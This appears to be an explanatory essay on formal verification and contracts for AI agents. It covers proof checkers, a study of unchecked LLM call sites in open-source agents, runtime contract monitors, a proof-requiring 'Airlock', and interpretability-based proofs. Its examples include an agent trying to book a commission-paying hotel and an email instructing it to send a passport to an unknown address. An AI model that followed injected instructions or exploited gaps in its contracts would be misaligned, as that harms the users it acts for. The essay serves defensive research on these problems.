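The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how useful it is to check outputs. OpenAI's proof came with a version that passed the checker in Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs. Mathematicians therefore didn't have to ask how often the model makes mistakes or whether it had solved similar problems before, questions that matter a great deal when nobody can check the answer.

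Software can benefit in the same way. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs in the code first. By comparison, experts once needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

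### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker shows that a statement is true, but people still have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. For example, if a programmer writes a contract for a sorting routine but doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, a checker will accept a proof for a routine that deletes all the data.

Mathematics has the same problem. To refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis formally, someone must define what counts as one step of a computation. If the definition let a machine multiply and divide numbers of any length in a single step, 3-SAT would have a fast algorithm, but that would not mean real computers could solve it quickly. A proof checker would still accept a refutation based on that definition. Readers can rule out this kind of mistake by reading the definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. In this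 case, researchers also posted simpler proofs within days.

The statements about the 123 libraries are deliberately narrow. One result shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they run one thread at a time. That rules out a common source of security holes for all those inputs, which no amount of sampling could do. It doesn't show that the library computes the right results, or that it is safe with larger inputs or several threads.

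Many useful tasks have no formal statement. Nobody can define a good conference in Lean, for example, which is the difficulty Christiano began with. A program can still check parts of a conference plan, such as whether it stays within budget and gives every speaker a room.

### Contracts where programs call models

Most programs that use language models rely on partial checks like these. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the checks in 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. It found 496 call sites, which are places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply.

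A missing check does not appear in the code, so the researchers needed to work out independently what each call site should require. One AI agent read the code and described what the call was for, without mentioning how the program currently handled it. A second agent, which never saw the code, used this description to list the constraints the call should satisfy. A third agent listed the constraints the code actually had, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked every stage and made 17,428 judgements in all.

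The model's output often controls what the program does. Of the outputs, 48% decided which operation came next or ran as code, and 73% of those never reached a person. Programs enforced 78% of their constraints in code. But 67% of the constraints in prompts were only requests to the model, which an error or a malicious instruction in the input could defeat.

At 82% of call sites, the program checked something both before and after the call, yet 63% of the expected constraints were unmet and only 5.3% of sites met all of theirs. For example, one agent, Codewhale, runs a reply as a Python program on the user's machine if the reply contains a certain kind of code block. Codewhale checks that the reply contains code but not that anyone has approved it.

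The 63% depends on how demanding the expected contracts were, and another team might have written shorter ones. The 5.3% is also a strict measure, because call sites had more than five expected constraints on average and a single gap made a call site fail. The tests on running software are more convincing. Weng and colleagues traced 114 of the gaps to 60 ways something harmful might happen, and made 38 of these happen. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped all 38.

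A program's response to a failed check matters as much as the check. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes software that checks a model's output against a contract. If the output fails, the software sends the error messages back so that the model can try again. If it still fails, the software can return a safe default or pass on the unchecked output so that the system keeps running. The second option loses partial correctness, because the program may then return an answer that breaks the contract.

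A useful check should also show whether the agent or something around it is at fault. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, split each contract into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. In their example, the contract guarantees that an agent will issue refunds only up to an authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid information about the limit. If that service fails, a monitor reports a failed assumption. If the information is valid and the agent tries to refund too much, the monitor reports a broken guarantee and can block the refund. The monitor contains no language model, so the same record always produces the same verdict.

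### Proof-carrying contracts

A system could also require an agent to prove that each action is allowed before taking it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which the agent can reach the outside world only through a program called the Airlock. Every request to use a tool must include a formal proof that the action keeps to the contract whatever happens next. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

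In the main example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock can do this without detecting the agency's conflict of interest or the trick in the email.

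The agent has to find a proof, which can be difficult, but checking one is easy. The family doesn't need to test the agent or know which model it uses. The guarantee is again partial, because an agent that can't find a proof can't act. If 30 days pass without the bookings and a visa, the Airlock ends the contract and returns the 300 euros it was holding as the agency's fee.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold for any agent, including a malicious one. They assume that the proof checker and the Airlock's software work correctly, that the agent has no other way to reach what the contract protects, and that the tools' descriptions are accurate. If the booking tool's description leaves out a fee that the hotel can add later, the agent can prove that it is within budget and the family will still pay more than 2,000 euros.

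The hotel ratings show how a system like this can still depend on a black box. Nobody can define a good hotel in logic, so the two sides agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt, and treat the model's rating as the truth. The Airlock guarantees that every hotel has a *recorded* rating of at least 7. If the model is wrong about one hotel in ten, the family can end up in a bad hotel even though the proof is valid. The Airlock keeps the first rating, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one, but the family still has to test the model to judge how good its ratings are.

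Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't fix a contract whose terms are wrong. They suggest that people reuse reviewed templates for common jobs such as payments and bookings, which would let them share the work of getting the wording right. So far they have developed the system for one agent under one contract.

### Proofs about a model's internals

Checking outputs doesn't show how the model will do on inputs it hasn't been given yet. A proof about the model itself could show this. The most direct method is to run the model on every possible input, which works only for tiny tasks. There are about 16.8 million lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so a computer can try them all. But a prompt of 1,000 pieces of text, each with 100,000 possibilities, has $10^{5000}$ possible versions.

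In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use knowledge of how a model works. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. Roughly, each model gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the one with the most weight. A proof can establish both facts from the model's parameters and combine them into a minimum accuracy over all lists, without checking every list.

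Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it could guarantee. Shorter proofs needed a better understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding led to stronger guarantees. The main obstacle was small, patternless irregularities in the parameters. Their effects mostly cancel out in practice, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add together. These allowances accumulate over several stages of computation until the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

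Later work has extended the method a little. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied small networks, with only 14,400 possible inputs, that learn the result of rearranging five objects twice in a row. For 45% of the networks, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% in about a third of the time it would take to try every input.

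Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, studied the problem behind the $3/n$ rule in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tested ways to estimate the chance of an output so rare that ordinary sampling would probably never produce it. One approach looks for inputs that make the output more likely, samples them more often and corrects for the oversampling. Another records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the rare case. Both did better than ordinary sampling on small language models, and the first did best, but neither gives a guaranteed limit on the chance.

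A full explanation of large models is still a very long way off. The same centre later released AlgZoo, a collection of small networks, as a challenge for researchers. Each network has fewer than 1,500 parameters, yet they still lack a full explanation.
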